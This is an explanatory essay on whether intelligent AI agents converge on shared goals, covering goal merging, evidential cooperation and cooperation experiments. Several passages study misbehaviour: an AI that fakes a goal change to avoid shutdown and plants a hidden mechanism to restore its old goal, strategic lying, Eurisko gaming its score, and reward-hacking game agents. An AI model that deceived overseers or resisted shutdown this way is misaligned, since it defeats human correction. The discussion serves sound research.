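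Waser accepts that his view is far from a consensus, and that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to cause trouble. To prevent this, he relies on moral emotions rather than foresight. He thinks people behave well mainly because of emotions such as guilt and shame, which they can't remove at will, and he wants machines to have similar emotions that they can't modify. He cites Eurisko, an early program that could rewrite its own rules. One rule earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The programmers eventually had to prevent Eurisko from changing some of its code. Waser's safeguard therefore depends on what designers build into a machine rather than on the machine's own reasoning.

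*Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* recommends advancing everybody's goals equally, but this also can't be anyone's only goal. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and each wants only to eat where the other wants to eat, they have no basis for a choice until one of them wants pizza for its own sake. Agents who adopted Waser's goal would also need other goals to advance, so it resembles a compromise goal with equal weights. The argument from foresight doesn't give an agent reason to adopt even this goal, because it supports only cooperative action, and only while others can help or punish the agent.

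### Petersen's argument from learning

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen tries to show how an AI could come to care about everyone's goals by working out what its own goal is. Programmers can't spell out a complex goal completely, so the AI would have to learn the rest. Even an instruction to maximize paperclips doesn't settle whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap in use.

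Learning requires some standard for telling right answers from wrong ones. If that standard is a further goal, then that goal was the AI's real final goal all along. Petersen instead proposes coherence as the standard. The AI adjusts its beliefs and its possible interpretations of its goal until they fit together as well as they can, and any of them can be revised.

Coherence alone doesn't make an agent ethical. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximize suffering. So he adds an argument about what makes an agent the same agent over time. It begins with the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who, like a man in an example of Parfit's, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will care when the day comes and will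 try to cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there. She seems less like one agent than like two in conflict, which suggests that a coherent agent has to treat its future self as a partner.

For an AI that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its goals. Petersen argues that because the AI's designers directed it towards their goals, just as it directs its descendants towards its own, it should interpret its goal in the light of what they wanted. If they built it to make paperclips, they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use, so it should leave some people alive to use them. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either, so the AI would look for the most coherent combination of everybody's goals. Petersen thinks that doing this is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

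If every step of the argument worked, AI systems built by different people would arrive at much the same final goal, which could support a shared overgoal. The weakest step is the one from understanding the designers' goals to adopting them. A translator can work out what a novelist meant by a word without sharing the novelist's politics. Even if there is no sharp line between understanding a goal and adopting it, the two can still be different, as day and night are. People's goals also conflict, so there may be several equally coherent ways to combine them, and two AI systems could settle on different ones.

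Petersen allows an exception. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the AI would have nothing to learn, and people would still be in serious trouble. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. For comparison, six independent claims, each with an 82% chance of being true, would all be true about 30% of the time.

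### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung considers two other arguments that a superintelligent machine would have good goals. The first is that moral reasoning and other kinds of reasoning develop together, which the philosopher Peter Railton suggests partly because psychopaths have some cognitive deficits. Dung replies that a machine could understand morality without caring about it. It might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. The second argument is that the machine could reconsider its goal, but it would normally have reason to keep it, as Bostrom argues.

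People do seem to revise their final goals. Dung suggests that their most basic goals may be biological drives, such as the need for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This answer seems inadequate, because people abandon religions and ambitions they had pursued for their own sake. Dung argues more convincingly that AI systems may differ from people in this respect, since training can fix their goals independently of their reasoning.

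The second argument, from Olle Häggström, combines the views that there are objective moral truths, that an intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, which philosophers call moral internalism. Together, these views seem to imply that a superintelligent machine would be motivated to act morally. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% towards internalism.

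Dung answers that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist can conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This changes how we describe the machine, but it doesn't prevent the machine from killing people.

Dung also points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Developers can train systems to excel at earning rewards that mean very little. Some game-playing systems, for example, learned to collect points by going in circles. But Dung leaves open whether every reward could teach a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks. If only certain rewards produce such general ability, highly capable systems might have more similar goals than the variety of possible goals would suggest.

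Even if all superintelligent machines were moral, they might not share a final goal. Suppose two parents each have a child struggling in the same lake, and each ought to save their own child first. The parents accept the same moral code but rank the outcomes differently. Moral reasoning could therefore lead to a shared final goal only if the correct morality ranked outcomes in the same order for everyone. Otherwise, it might lead only to cooperation.

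### Changing one's goals to gain trust

Agents might also change their final goals on purpose. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) expect three conditions to hold in most such cases: the agent believes the change will serve its old goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

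Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and would make 1,000 tonnes if people left it running. People who distrust it have a 90% chance of shutting it down before it makes any. If it changed its goal to give half the weight to people's wishes, it would make only 400 tonnes, but people who could see the change would leave it running.

| What the AI does | Expected tonnes of paperclips |
|---|---|
| Keeps its goal, and people know | 100 |
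| Changes its goal, and people can see the change | 400 |
| Changes its goal, but people can't tell | 40 |
| Keeps its goal, but people think it has changed | 1,000 |

Changing its goal would serve the AI's original goal, but only if people could see that it had changed. Fooling them would serve the original goal even better, so they have good reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI could make its code easier to read, or submit it to a program that reports only the AI's utility function. People would also have to check for a hidden mechanism that would restore the old goal later. An AI that had really changed would want to find such a mechanism too, because its earlier self had a reason to plant one and erase the memory of doing so.

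If the AI were so powerful that people had only a 10% chance of shutting it down, it could expect 900 tonnes by keeping its goal and would have no reason to change. Miller and his co-authors accept that an agent far more powerful than all the others can keep whatever goal it has. They add that even such an agent might treat life on Earth well to send a useful signal to powerful agents it expects to meet elsewhere in the universe.

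An AI with a good reputation sometimes doesn't need to change its goals to be trusted. But an AI that can rewrite itself has less to lose by cheating, because it can regain people's trust afterwards by changing its goals. Others may also become suspicious of an AI that could make itself trustworthy and hasn't. Miller and his colleagues compare this to a spell that forces a person to tell the truth. If everyone could cast it before a first date, anyone who didn't would look dishonest.

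A change that improves an agent's prospects won't always make it more honest. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If it can't tell which it faces, it will just raid the surrounding fields. Suppose the AI loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 in a raid. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. The AI then loses an average of 50. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and raids the fields, so the AI loses only 20.

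An agent could make itself harder to exploit by changing its own goals. An AI might give itself an intense dislike of giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. Defining blackmail would be hard, since a barista also withholds coffee until the customer pays. An AI might also make itself hate accepting less than $80 of a disputed $100, though this would backfire against an opponent that had done the same. A paperclip maximizer that expected to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would make them out of spite and serve its original goal.

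Self-modification could therefore lead to cooperative action, or to something like a compromise goal if the AI gives weight to people's wishes. It could also give an intelligent agent some of the conflict-seeking preferences that make settlements harder to reach. Miller and his co-authors think this conflicts only with a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't deny that each combination is possible in some environment.

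### Nearly identical goals under extreme competition

Miller and colleagues think that AI systems might converge on nearly the same utility function if many of them compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, all have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to limit the competition. Suppose each system's income depends on finding allies, and allies can see how much weight it gives to treating them well. A system that gives this 51% of the weight will attract allies away from one that gives it 50%. To survive, each system has to keep raising that percentage until its original goal has almost no weight.

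If the systems could coordinate, they might agree to cap this weight and keep more of their original goals. In this model, cooperating better would therefore preserve the differences between their goals.

Two agents with nearly identical utility functions also don't share an overgoal if each function refers to the agent that holds it. If two AI systems each care almost entirely about their own survival and only one can survive, they want opposite outcomes, like the two candidates for mayor in the first section.

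There may not be a single best utility function either. The best one near a black hole might be a poor one in the empty space between galaxies. It might also depend on what others want. Suppose AI systems dispute prizes worth 10, and each system is either aggressive or passive. An aggressive system takes the whole prize from a passive one, two passive systems split it, and two aggressive systems fight and lose 5 each. If *a* is the proportion of aggressive systems, an aggressive system averages

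10(1 − *a*) − 5*a*,

and a passive one averages 5(1 − *a*). These are equal when *a* is one half. If more than half were aggressive, passive systems would do better, and if fewer were, aggressive systems would. So equally intelligent systems would continue to have two different utility functions.

### Merging goals by agreement

Agents could also choose a joint goal and build a machine to pursue it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, derive a version of a well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about what such a machine should do. Suppose two parties with the same beliefs give their decisions to one machine, which can choose between policies at random. If its policy is on the Pareto frontier, then for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ it maximizes the expected value of

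*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the parties' utilities, and the weights are at least zero and add up to 1.

The proof is geometric. We plot each policy as a point, with one party's expected utility on each axis. Because the machine can mix policies at random, the points form a shape with no dents. This means we can draw a straight line through any point on the Pareto frontier so that the whole shape lies on one side of the line. The slope of that line gives the weights.

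Suppose a woman and her flatmate share a robot gardener. She mainly wants vegetables, and he mainly wants flowers. The last column gives her utility a weight of 0.7 and his a weight of 0.3:

| Plan | Her utility | His utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables only | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Flowers only | 0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Mixed beds | 8 | 6 | 7.4 |

The robot plants mixed beds, and it would do so for any weight on her utility between one third and three quarters. If her weight were 0.8, it would plant only vegetables, because that would score 8 and mixed beds would score 7.6. He would then get nothing, so if he could get 3 by digging a small plot himself, he would refuse to share the robot on these terms.

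Harsanyi's theorem doesn't set the weights, so the parties have to bargain over them. Suppose the woman finds another gardener and could get 8.5 without her flatmate, while his fallback is still 3. She would then reject mixed beds every year. They could agree to plant mixed beds in three years out of five and only vegetables in the other two, giving her an average of 8.8 and him 3.6. This plan is optimal only if her weight is 0.75 and his is 0.25. Her better fallback has changed the compromise goal, although neither person's preferences about the garden have changed.

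An agent whose goal gets 1% of the weight in a merger can end up with much less than 1% of the resources. A commenter on a December 2025 talk by the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagined a large agent that wants paperclips merging with a smaller one that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power. The merged agent would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and the commenter suggested that both could gain. But if both need the same steel and each values every additional tonne as much as the last, the merged agent would make no staples, because each tonne adds 0.99 to the weighted sum as paperclips and only 0.01 as staples. If each agent's utility instead grew with the square root of the steel used for its goal, about 0.01% of the steel would go to staples. An agent that wanted 1% of the steel would do better to write that share into the agreement.

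If the parties' utilities are exactly opposed, merging achieves nothing. Suppose one party's utility is *U* and the other's is −*U*. With equal weights, the sum is

0.5*U* − 0.5*U* = 0

for every outcome, so the merged agent has no reason to prefer anything to anything else. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the sum is 0.4*U*, and the merged agent ranks outcomes exactly as the first party does. The second party would have no reason to join.

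The compromise goal also changes when new members join. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that merge their goals with equal weights. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave them with 10 units each of paperclips and thumbtacks, and submission would leave them with 30 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their merged goal, war is worth 10 and submission 15, so they submit. By merging and then submitting, the agent that originally wanted only paperclips has agreed to help eliminate them.

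The paperclip maximizer could have protected itself by agreeing to the first merger only on the condition that no later change could reduce the expected number of paperclips. But the thumbtack maximizer would then have had less reason to trust it, because it would still be consulting its old goal and so wouldn't have entirely given that goal up.

Agreement can therefore produce a compromise goal, and even a single final goal if the members merge into one agent. The goal they reach depends on who joins, in what order, and how well each could do alone. Two groups of equally intelligent agents could each merge completely and still end up opposed to each other.

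### Weights that change with experience

Harsanyi's result assumes that the parties have the same beliefs. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can be a mistake when the parties' beliefs differ. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half, and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

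If the robot splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights would carry it out. A robot with equal weights, for example, would always cut the cake in half, because 20 is more than half of 30.

Critch and Russell prove that a machine on the Pareto frontier has to multiply each party's initial weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and Alice gave a 90% chance to the cake being red while Bob gave it 10%. If the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for an equal split. If they had been only 60% sure of their predictions, the weights would have become 0.6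 and 0.4, and giving her the whole cake would have scored 18, so the machine would have split it.

Over many observations, these shifts can almost eliminate one party's influence. Suppose the parties start with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the machine observes ten events. If the first party had given each event a 50% chance and the second an 80% chance, the second party's weight rises to about 0.98. Skill at prediction therefore affects whose goal the machine serves. But neither party has adopted the other's goal, and the loser may regret the agreement. Critch and Russell note that the scheme works only if the parties remain willing to honour it after the machine has settled their bets.

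They also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the parties came to agree, the weights would stop shifting.

### Competition that selects preferences

Competition can also change which goals are common without any agent changing its own goals. Basketball teams are full of tall people because they select for height, not because playing makes people taller. Similarly, if agents that care about their partners survive more often than selfish ones, a population may become more caring.

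In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, an agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own always cooperates, and a selfish agent always defects. Suppose a proportion *x* of the population is caring and agents meet at random. A caring agent averages 3*x*, while a selfish one averages 1 + 4*x*, which is always more. If agents that earn more become more common, the caring ones will die out.

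Partner choice can reverse this. Suppose each agent has a probability *r* of being with its own kind, because caring agents recognize and choose each other, and otherwise meets someone at random. A caring agent then averages

3(*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*),

and a selfish one averages 1 + 4(1 − *r*)*x*. If *r* is above one half, caring agents always earn more and eventually take over. If *r* is below one third, they die out. In between, the population settles into a mixture. When *r* is 0.4, for example, a third of the agents are caring, and both kinds average 1.8.

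Intelligence affects this process mainly by changing *r*. Caring agents raise *r* when they get better at recognizing each other, and selfish agents lower it when they get better at passing as caring. If a selfish agent foresees that nobody will choose it and rewrites its own preferences, its intelligence has changed what it wants. Miller et al. describe this self-modification, which could happen even if no agents died out.

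Millidge argues that selection of this kind produced much of what people value. In his talk, he responds to a fear, taken from the writer Scott Alexander, that fierce competition between AI systems would eliminate every value except survival and reproduction. Millidge points out that human kindness, friendship and love evolved under fierce competition, because people who formed groups could beat people who fought alone. In his view, anger and envy also helped, by making people punish cheats and resist anyone who became too powerful.

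He expects competition to favour cooperative values among AI systems only if the agents have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, remember how others have behaved, communicate well, and have a reason to guard against cheating. Their computing power must also be limited. Rules such as "don't steal" are useful to agents with limited computing power because they save them from calculating whether each theft would benefit them. An AI that could do the calculation every time might not need the rule, so greater intelligence could remove one of the pressures that produced human values.

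A commenter on the talk objected that following a rule, even without thinking, isn't the same as caring. People drop a habit once they see that it no longer helps them, as when they switch to a better appointment calendar, and an AI that cooperated out of habit could stop just as easily. This is a good objection to treating every cooperative habit as a value, but it doesn't apply to the caring agents in the model above, which cooperate even when defecting would earn them more.

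Selection also doesn't seem to favour one goal for everyone. Many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Millidge explains that when one species does very well, others evolve to counter it, which reduces its advantage and leaves room for different strategies. He expects a world of many AI systems to be diverse for similar reasons, although he accepts that they might eventually merge into one.

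Agents would come closest to sharing one goal if each cared equally about all the others, since they would then rank outcomes in the same order. But partner choice rewards agents only for caring about those who might choose them as partners. It could produce alliances whose members are loyal to each other but care nothing for outsiders, and two such alliances could still fight over the same land.

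## Cooperation with agents one never meets

An agent can't trade with strangers it will never meet, punish them, read their code or choose them as partners. Some decision theorists think an agent may still have reason to help them, because its choice is evidence of what others who reason the same way will choose.

### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a simplified version of one of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply C or D without talking to the others. A player who replies C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a player who replies D gets $5. The letter also says that all the players think about problems like this in similar ways.

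Each player gets $38 if everyone replies C and $5 if everyone replies D. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D.

Hofstadter answers that the letter calls for players to work out their reply, as schoolchildren work out 507 divided by 13, rather than choose it. If reasoning leads one player to C, it will lead the others to C as well, so the only possible results are twenty Cs or twenty Ds, and twenty Cs are better for everyone. A player called Dennis can't improve on this with the rule "reply C unless your name is Dennis". If the others think as he does, they will make exceptions for themselves too, and everybody will reply D.

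Hofstadter thought the United States and the Soviet Union remained in conflict because they had not recognized how symmetrical their positions were. Oesterheld expects the idea to have few uses on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. In one of his examples, a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting these games tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will reply D. If she believes him, she expects $2 from the one cooperator whatever she does, so she gains $5 by replying D herself. If he tells every player much the same thing, nearly all of them reply D.

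Predicting others well can therefore make this kind of cooperation harder. The players could protect themselves by committing to C before hearing any predictions.

### The causal objection

According to causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action only by what it causes. A player's reply doesn't cause anyone else's, so under this theory she should reply D. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should also consider what its action is evidence for, so she should reply C if the other players are similar enough to her.

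The theories also disagree about Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers an agent a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is evidence that the million is there, but taking both adds $1,000 to whatever the closed box contains. Fourny (2017) links taking both boxes to game theory's standard assumption that an agent's choice is independent of the past.

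Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory more convincing, but many experts disagree. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, about 30% would take both boxes and about 20% would take one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

Critics often object that evidential reasoning seems to give bad medical advice. In an example from Yudkowsky, people with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum helps protect against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum suggests that a person has the gene, but refusing gum for that reason would be foolish.

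Oesterheld replies that in this case a gene influences the choice, whereas players who think alike reach the same answer by the same reasoning. Some decision theories take account of shared reasoning but not the gene's influence, so they recommend both chewing gum and cooperating. He adds that even evidential decision theory may recommend gum. If the gene works by making people crave gum, someone who refuses gum because of a theory learns little about her genes from that choice.

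Causal decision theorists would also cooperate in some of these games. Suppose a woman learns that a machine will copy her tonight and that the copies will play Hofstadter's game tomorrow. If she can bind herself today to reply C, she will cause all her copies to reply C, so she has reason to do it. But her commitment can't affect agents that weren't copied from her. A commenter on Armstrong's paper about the orthogonality thesis noted that an agent that started with causal decision theory and rewrote itself to keep such commitments still wouldn't trade with agents in other possible worlds. Intelligent agents that start with different decision theories may therefore never agree about whether to cooperate with distant strangers.

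### Helping across a large universe

The universe may be large enough to contain vast numbers of intelligent agents that can never affect each other. Oesterheld argues that such agents are in much the same position as Hofstadter's players, and that each has reason to advance the others' goals in its own region. Treutlein (2023) calls this evidential cooperation and models it mathematically in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

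Suppose a forester wants as many forests as possible, and a librarian in a distant galaxy wants as many libraries as possible. Both care about the whole universe. The forester lives on rocky ground, where the effort of growing one forest would build three libraries. The librarian lives on fertile soil with little stone, where the effort of building one library would grow three forests. The table gives the total number of forests, followed by the total number of libraries:

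| | Librarian grows forests | Librarian builds a library |
|---|---|---|
| Forester builds libraries | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Forester grows a forest | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, if the two agents' choices always match, each gets 3 by helping and 1 by not helping. They don't need to send messages or check what the other did.

But if the forester cares only about forests on its own planet, it gains nothing from the librarian's forests. By helping the librarian, it would lose the one forest it could have grown.

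The choices don't have to match every time. If they match with probability *m*, the forester expects 3*m* forests if it helps and 1 + 3(1 − *m*) if it doesn't, so helping is better when *m* is above two thirds. In general, Oesterheld shows that an agent in this position should help if

*b* > *a*/(*p* − *q*).

Suppose each agent can produce either *a* for its own goal or *b* for the other's. The other agent helps with probability *p* if the first helps, and with probability *q* if the first doesn't. If *p* is 51% and *q* is 50%, helping serves the first agent's goal better only if *b* is more than 100 times *a*.

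With many agents, even such a weak connection can be enough to make helping worthwhile. Imagine a billion agents, half of them foresters and half librarians. If one forester decides to help, it should raise its estimate of the chance that each of the others helps by one percentage point. It then expects five million more librarians to grow forests, which adds 15 million forests, and five million more foresters to build libraries, which removes 5 million. The expected net gain is 10 million forests, and the forester has given up only one. A causal decision theorist would count only the forest given up.

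The result depends on how many of these agents share the forester's goal. If more than three quarters were foresters, they would give up more forests than the librarians grew. Treutlein's general condition likewise weighs what an agent expects to gain from those with other goals against what it expects to lose when those who share its goal also compromise.

An agent whose choices are evidence only about near copies of itself therefore gains nothing, because the copies already want what it wants. Oesterheld doubts that the evidence is limited to near copies, because the same decision theory can be combined with almost any goal. His argument for cooperation relies on this version of the orthogonality thesis. It also applies to agents with terrible goals, such as the sadists in one of his examples, who play Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars and all get to torture more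 by cooperating.

The gains can shrink quickly if agents think that most others share their own goal. Treutlein considers a model with two goals in which each agent can divide its resources between them. The value of the resources that an agent spends on a goal grows with their square root. If the two groups are alike in every other way, the best equal compromise works out as follows:

| Chance that another agent has the other goal | Share of resources each agent gives to the other goal | Gain for each |
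|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

If the value grows with the logarithm of the resources instead, the gains shrink more slowly.

### What the argument assumes

Evidential cooperation works only if several things are true of the agents:

- Their choices are correlated. This is a fact about how they reason.
- They use a decision theory that counts the correlation. This is also a fact about how they reason.
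- They know roughly what the others want and can provide some of it. This depends on their knowledge and resources.
- They care about what happens in distant places. This is a fact about their preferences.

The agents must also have something to gain from cooperating, which depends on both their preferences and their circumstances. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants paperclips and a king in another universe who wants staples. If their steel is equally good for making paperclips and staples, they have no reason to help each other, no matter how similarly they reason.

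Greater intelligence could help an agent understand the correlation and work out what distant civilizations are likely to want. But if an agent cares only about its own planet, greater intelligence wouldn't make it care about anything elsewhere. In another example from Oesterheld, an imaginary species thinks even more than people do about problems like Newcomb's, but cares only about its own members. They can't exist under our laws of physics, so nobody here could do anything for them.

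It may also be hard to guess what distant agents want accurately enough to help them. Yudkowsky argues that a small error could ruin the result. For example, someone who understood everything about human values except boredom might fill the universe with a single pleasant experience, repeated forever. Oesterheld thinks that human values are less fragile than this. He adds that a slightly mistaken attempt to help one species might still help another with slightly different values. This is more likely if values vary continuously across species than if they form separate clusters, but nobody has the evidence to say which is true.

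### Converging on an average goal

Another commenter on Armstrong's paper asked whether this kind of trade would make goals converge after all. The commenter suggested that very powerful agents should converge on an average of all their utility functions if they use timeless decision theory, which takes into account the connection between agents that reason alike.

Oesterheld similarly argues that all the cooperating agents should maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that don't favour the agent doing the calculation. Suppose two agents can each produce either 10 units for themselves or 11 for the other. If each gives its own goal 20% more weight, it values its own 10 units at 12, so neither helps and each gets 10. With equal weights, both help and each gets 11. Treutlein proves that cooperating agents can reach the Pareto frontier only if they all maximize the same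 weighted sum, much as a machine serving two parties must when they agree to merge their goals.

But an equally weighted average can leave an agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Suppose a drought hits the librarian's planet, so that the librarian can grow only half a forest with the effort it takes to build one library. The forester can still build three libraries instead of growing one forest. If a forest and a library count equally, both agents should build libraries, which produces four libraries and no forests. The forester could have had one forest by ignoring the librarian, so it has no reason to cooperate on these terms.

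The librarian and the forester can still find a plan that benefits both. If the librarian spends all its effort on forests and the forester spends two fifths of its effort on libraries, the result is 1.1 forests and 1.2 libraries, compared with one of each if they don't cooperate. This plan maximizes a weighted sum of forests and libraries only if a forest counts three times as much as a library.

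Treutlein therefore prefers to set the weights with a bargaining rule, such as Nash's, that distant agents might all find natural. Such rules start from what each agent would get if bargaining failed, but it's unclear what that is when nobody bargains. It could be what each agent gets when they all pursue their own goals. It could also depend on what they would threaten to do to each other, but then the compromise can leave an agent worse off than it would be without cooperation.

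Groups of agents may also prefer to compromise only among themselves, which can hurt outsiders. For example, when the forester builds libraries, a third agent that likes the birds in the forester's forest loses them. Treutlein shows that whether a stable compromise exists can depend on what agents expect the remaining agents to do when a group breaks away. If the remaining agents would go back to pursuing their own goals, then in some cases every possible compromise gives some group a reason to leave.

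Treutlein also studies dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a dependency equilibrium, each agent makes the choice that is best for it, given what that choice implies about the others' choices. Any outcome that is a Pareto improvement on everyone just pursuing their own goals can be such an equilibrium. Like the commitment folk theorem, this result shows that many forms of cooperation are possible, but not which one the agents will choose.

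Even if all the agents settled on the same weights, they would have a compromise goal rather than a shared overgoal. The forester would build libraries only because doing so was evidence of more forests elsewhere. If it learned that no librarian reasoned as it did, it would go back to growing forests.

Researchers have since examined related questions, such as whether people's choices are similar enough to those of AI systems for this reasoning to apply to both. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists this work in its *Overview*, which states that the subject is not currently a CLR research priority.

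### Fear of someone stronger

An argument from an internet forum applies similar reasoning to agents of unequal power. However strong an agent is, it may one day meet a stronger one and want to be treated well. It should therefore treat weaker agents well, as part of a rule that agents at every level of power have reason to follow. By this reasoning, an AI that could destroy humanity would leave people a small, safe territory, in case it later met an older and more powerful AI from another civilization.

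This argument combines two reasons for an AI to be kind to people. The AI might expect a stronger agent to find out how it treated people and reward or punish it accordingly. This is an ordinary concern for reputation, which a causal decision theorist can share. Or the AI might take its own kindness as evidence that stronger agents are also kind, even if they never find out how it behaved. This is superrationality, and it requires the premises above.

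Fear of punishment seems to be a strong reason for an AI to be kind when kindness requires giving up little, such as the sunlight that reaches Earth. Suppose the AI values energy in proportion to the amount, and a stronger agent would punish it for harming people by taking everything it has. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI should leave Earth alone if harming people would raise its chance of this punishment by more than 1 in 2.2 billion.

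But the AI could also imagine a stronger agent that would destroy it for leaving potential rivals alive. If it thought both were equally likely, the two fears would cancel out. One commenter compared the AI, which sees only an empty universe, to a lion that has heard stories about dragons but never seen one. Lions that ignore the stories will eat more gazelles and have more cubs, and even if a dragon eventually punishes them, that won't save the gazelles they have eaten.

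Other commenters asked what would enforce the rule between agents of very different strength, since agents can lie about their strength and past behavior. The author suggested that the alliance could develop reliable ways to investigate its members and prove what they had done. But a powerful AI could destroy the evidence along with its victims, and investigators might take millions of years to arrive.

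An alliance that includes weak members also has to spend resources negotiating with them, protecting them and tracking how others treat them. One commenter argued that this could take more resources than humanity would ever give back. The author replied that protecting a small territory would take very little of a powerful alliance's resources, and that the alliance could concentrate on defence at first. That may be enough if the alliance has plenty of time, but it could lose to a rival that spared nobody and used everything it seized to grow faster.

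Agents that are confident of their own supremacy pose a further problem. Oesterheld gives the example of a long line of players who don't know their positions. Each can either take $2 or give $5 to the next player in line. If they all reason alike, they should all give. In a line of 100, each can then expect $4.95 on average instead of $2, although nobody can repay the player who helped them. Similarly, a civilization that doesn't know how many others are stronger than itself has reason to spare a much weaker one it finds.

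If the players know their positions, the one at the front has nobody to receive money from, so she takes the $2. The second player foresees this and takes $2 as well, and every player down the line can reason the same way. A commenter on the forum raised the same problem about an agent that knows it is the strongest anywhere. The author answered that no agent could be sure of this, because the universe is 13.8 billion years old and older civilizations might be hidden or very far away.

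The player at the front will also give if the players all made a binding commitment to do so before they learned their positions. Oesterheld points out that some decision theories have the same effect without an explicit promise, because an agent that uses them follows whatever commitment it would have wanted to make before it knew its position. But an agent that uses another theory and already believes it is at the front has no reason to make such a commitment. The rule therefore gives people the least protection from an AI with good evidence that nobody stronger exists.

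## Experiments on intelligence and cooperation in people and AI models

Researchers study cooperation by having people and AI models play games in which cooperating would benefit them. Some experiments compare more and less intelligent players in the same game. Others use similar players and vary what they can gain.

### Test scores and cooperation among students

*Are smarter groups more cooperative* (Jones, 2008) compared repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. For every 100 points higher a school's average score was on the SAT, an American college admissions test, its students cooperated 5% to 8% more often. The political scientist Robert Axelrod recommends encouraging players to be patient and perceptive, and Jones suggests that more intelligent groups behave this way without being told to.

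The pattern held in a variety of robustness tests, but it comes from comparing schools rather than individuals. Schools with high scores may also have richer students, or students who trust each other more. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a forum post about the result, notes that universities differ from each other less than the whole population does, and that every player was human, so the result has no implications for aliens or machines that lack human motivations.

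### Sorting players by intelligence

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the link between intelligence and cooperation. They gave university students an intelligence test and invited them back two days later, grouped with others who had similar scores. They didn't explain how they had formed the groups, and of the roughly 100 participants they later asked, only one or two guessed that it was by intelligence.

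Each student then played a repeated game for about 45 minutes. After every round, the game continued with a fixed probability. When it ended, the student started again with a new partner from the same group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| First player defects | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

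When the chance of another round was 75%, both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. The rate then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group.

The groups differed most clearly in how often they defected after a round in which both players had cooperated. Players in the lower-scoring group did so more often. Defecting at that point gains 2 points, but if the partner then defects for the rest of the game, each later round brings 25 points instead of 48. The game lasts three more rounds on average, so the defector would lose an expected 69 points. The researchers compare this behavior to goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it.

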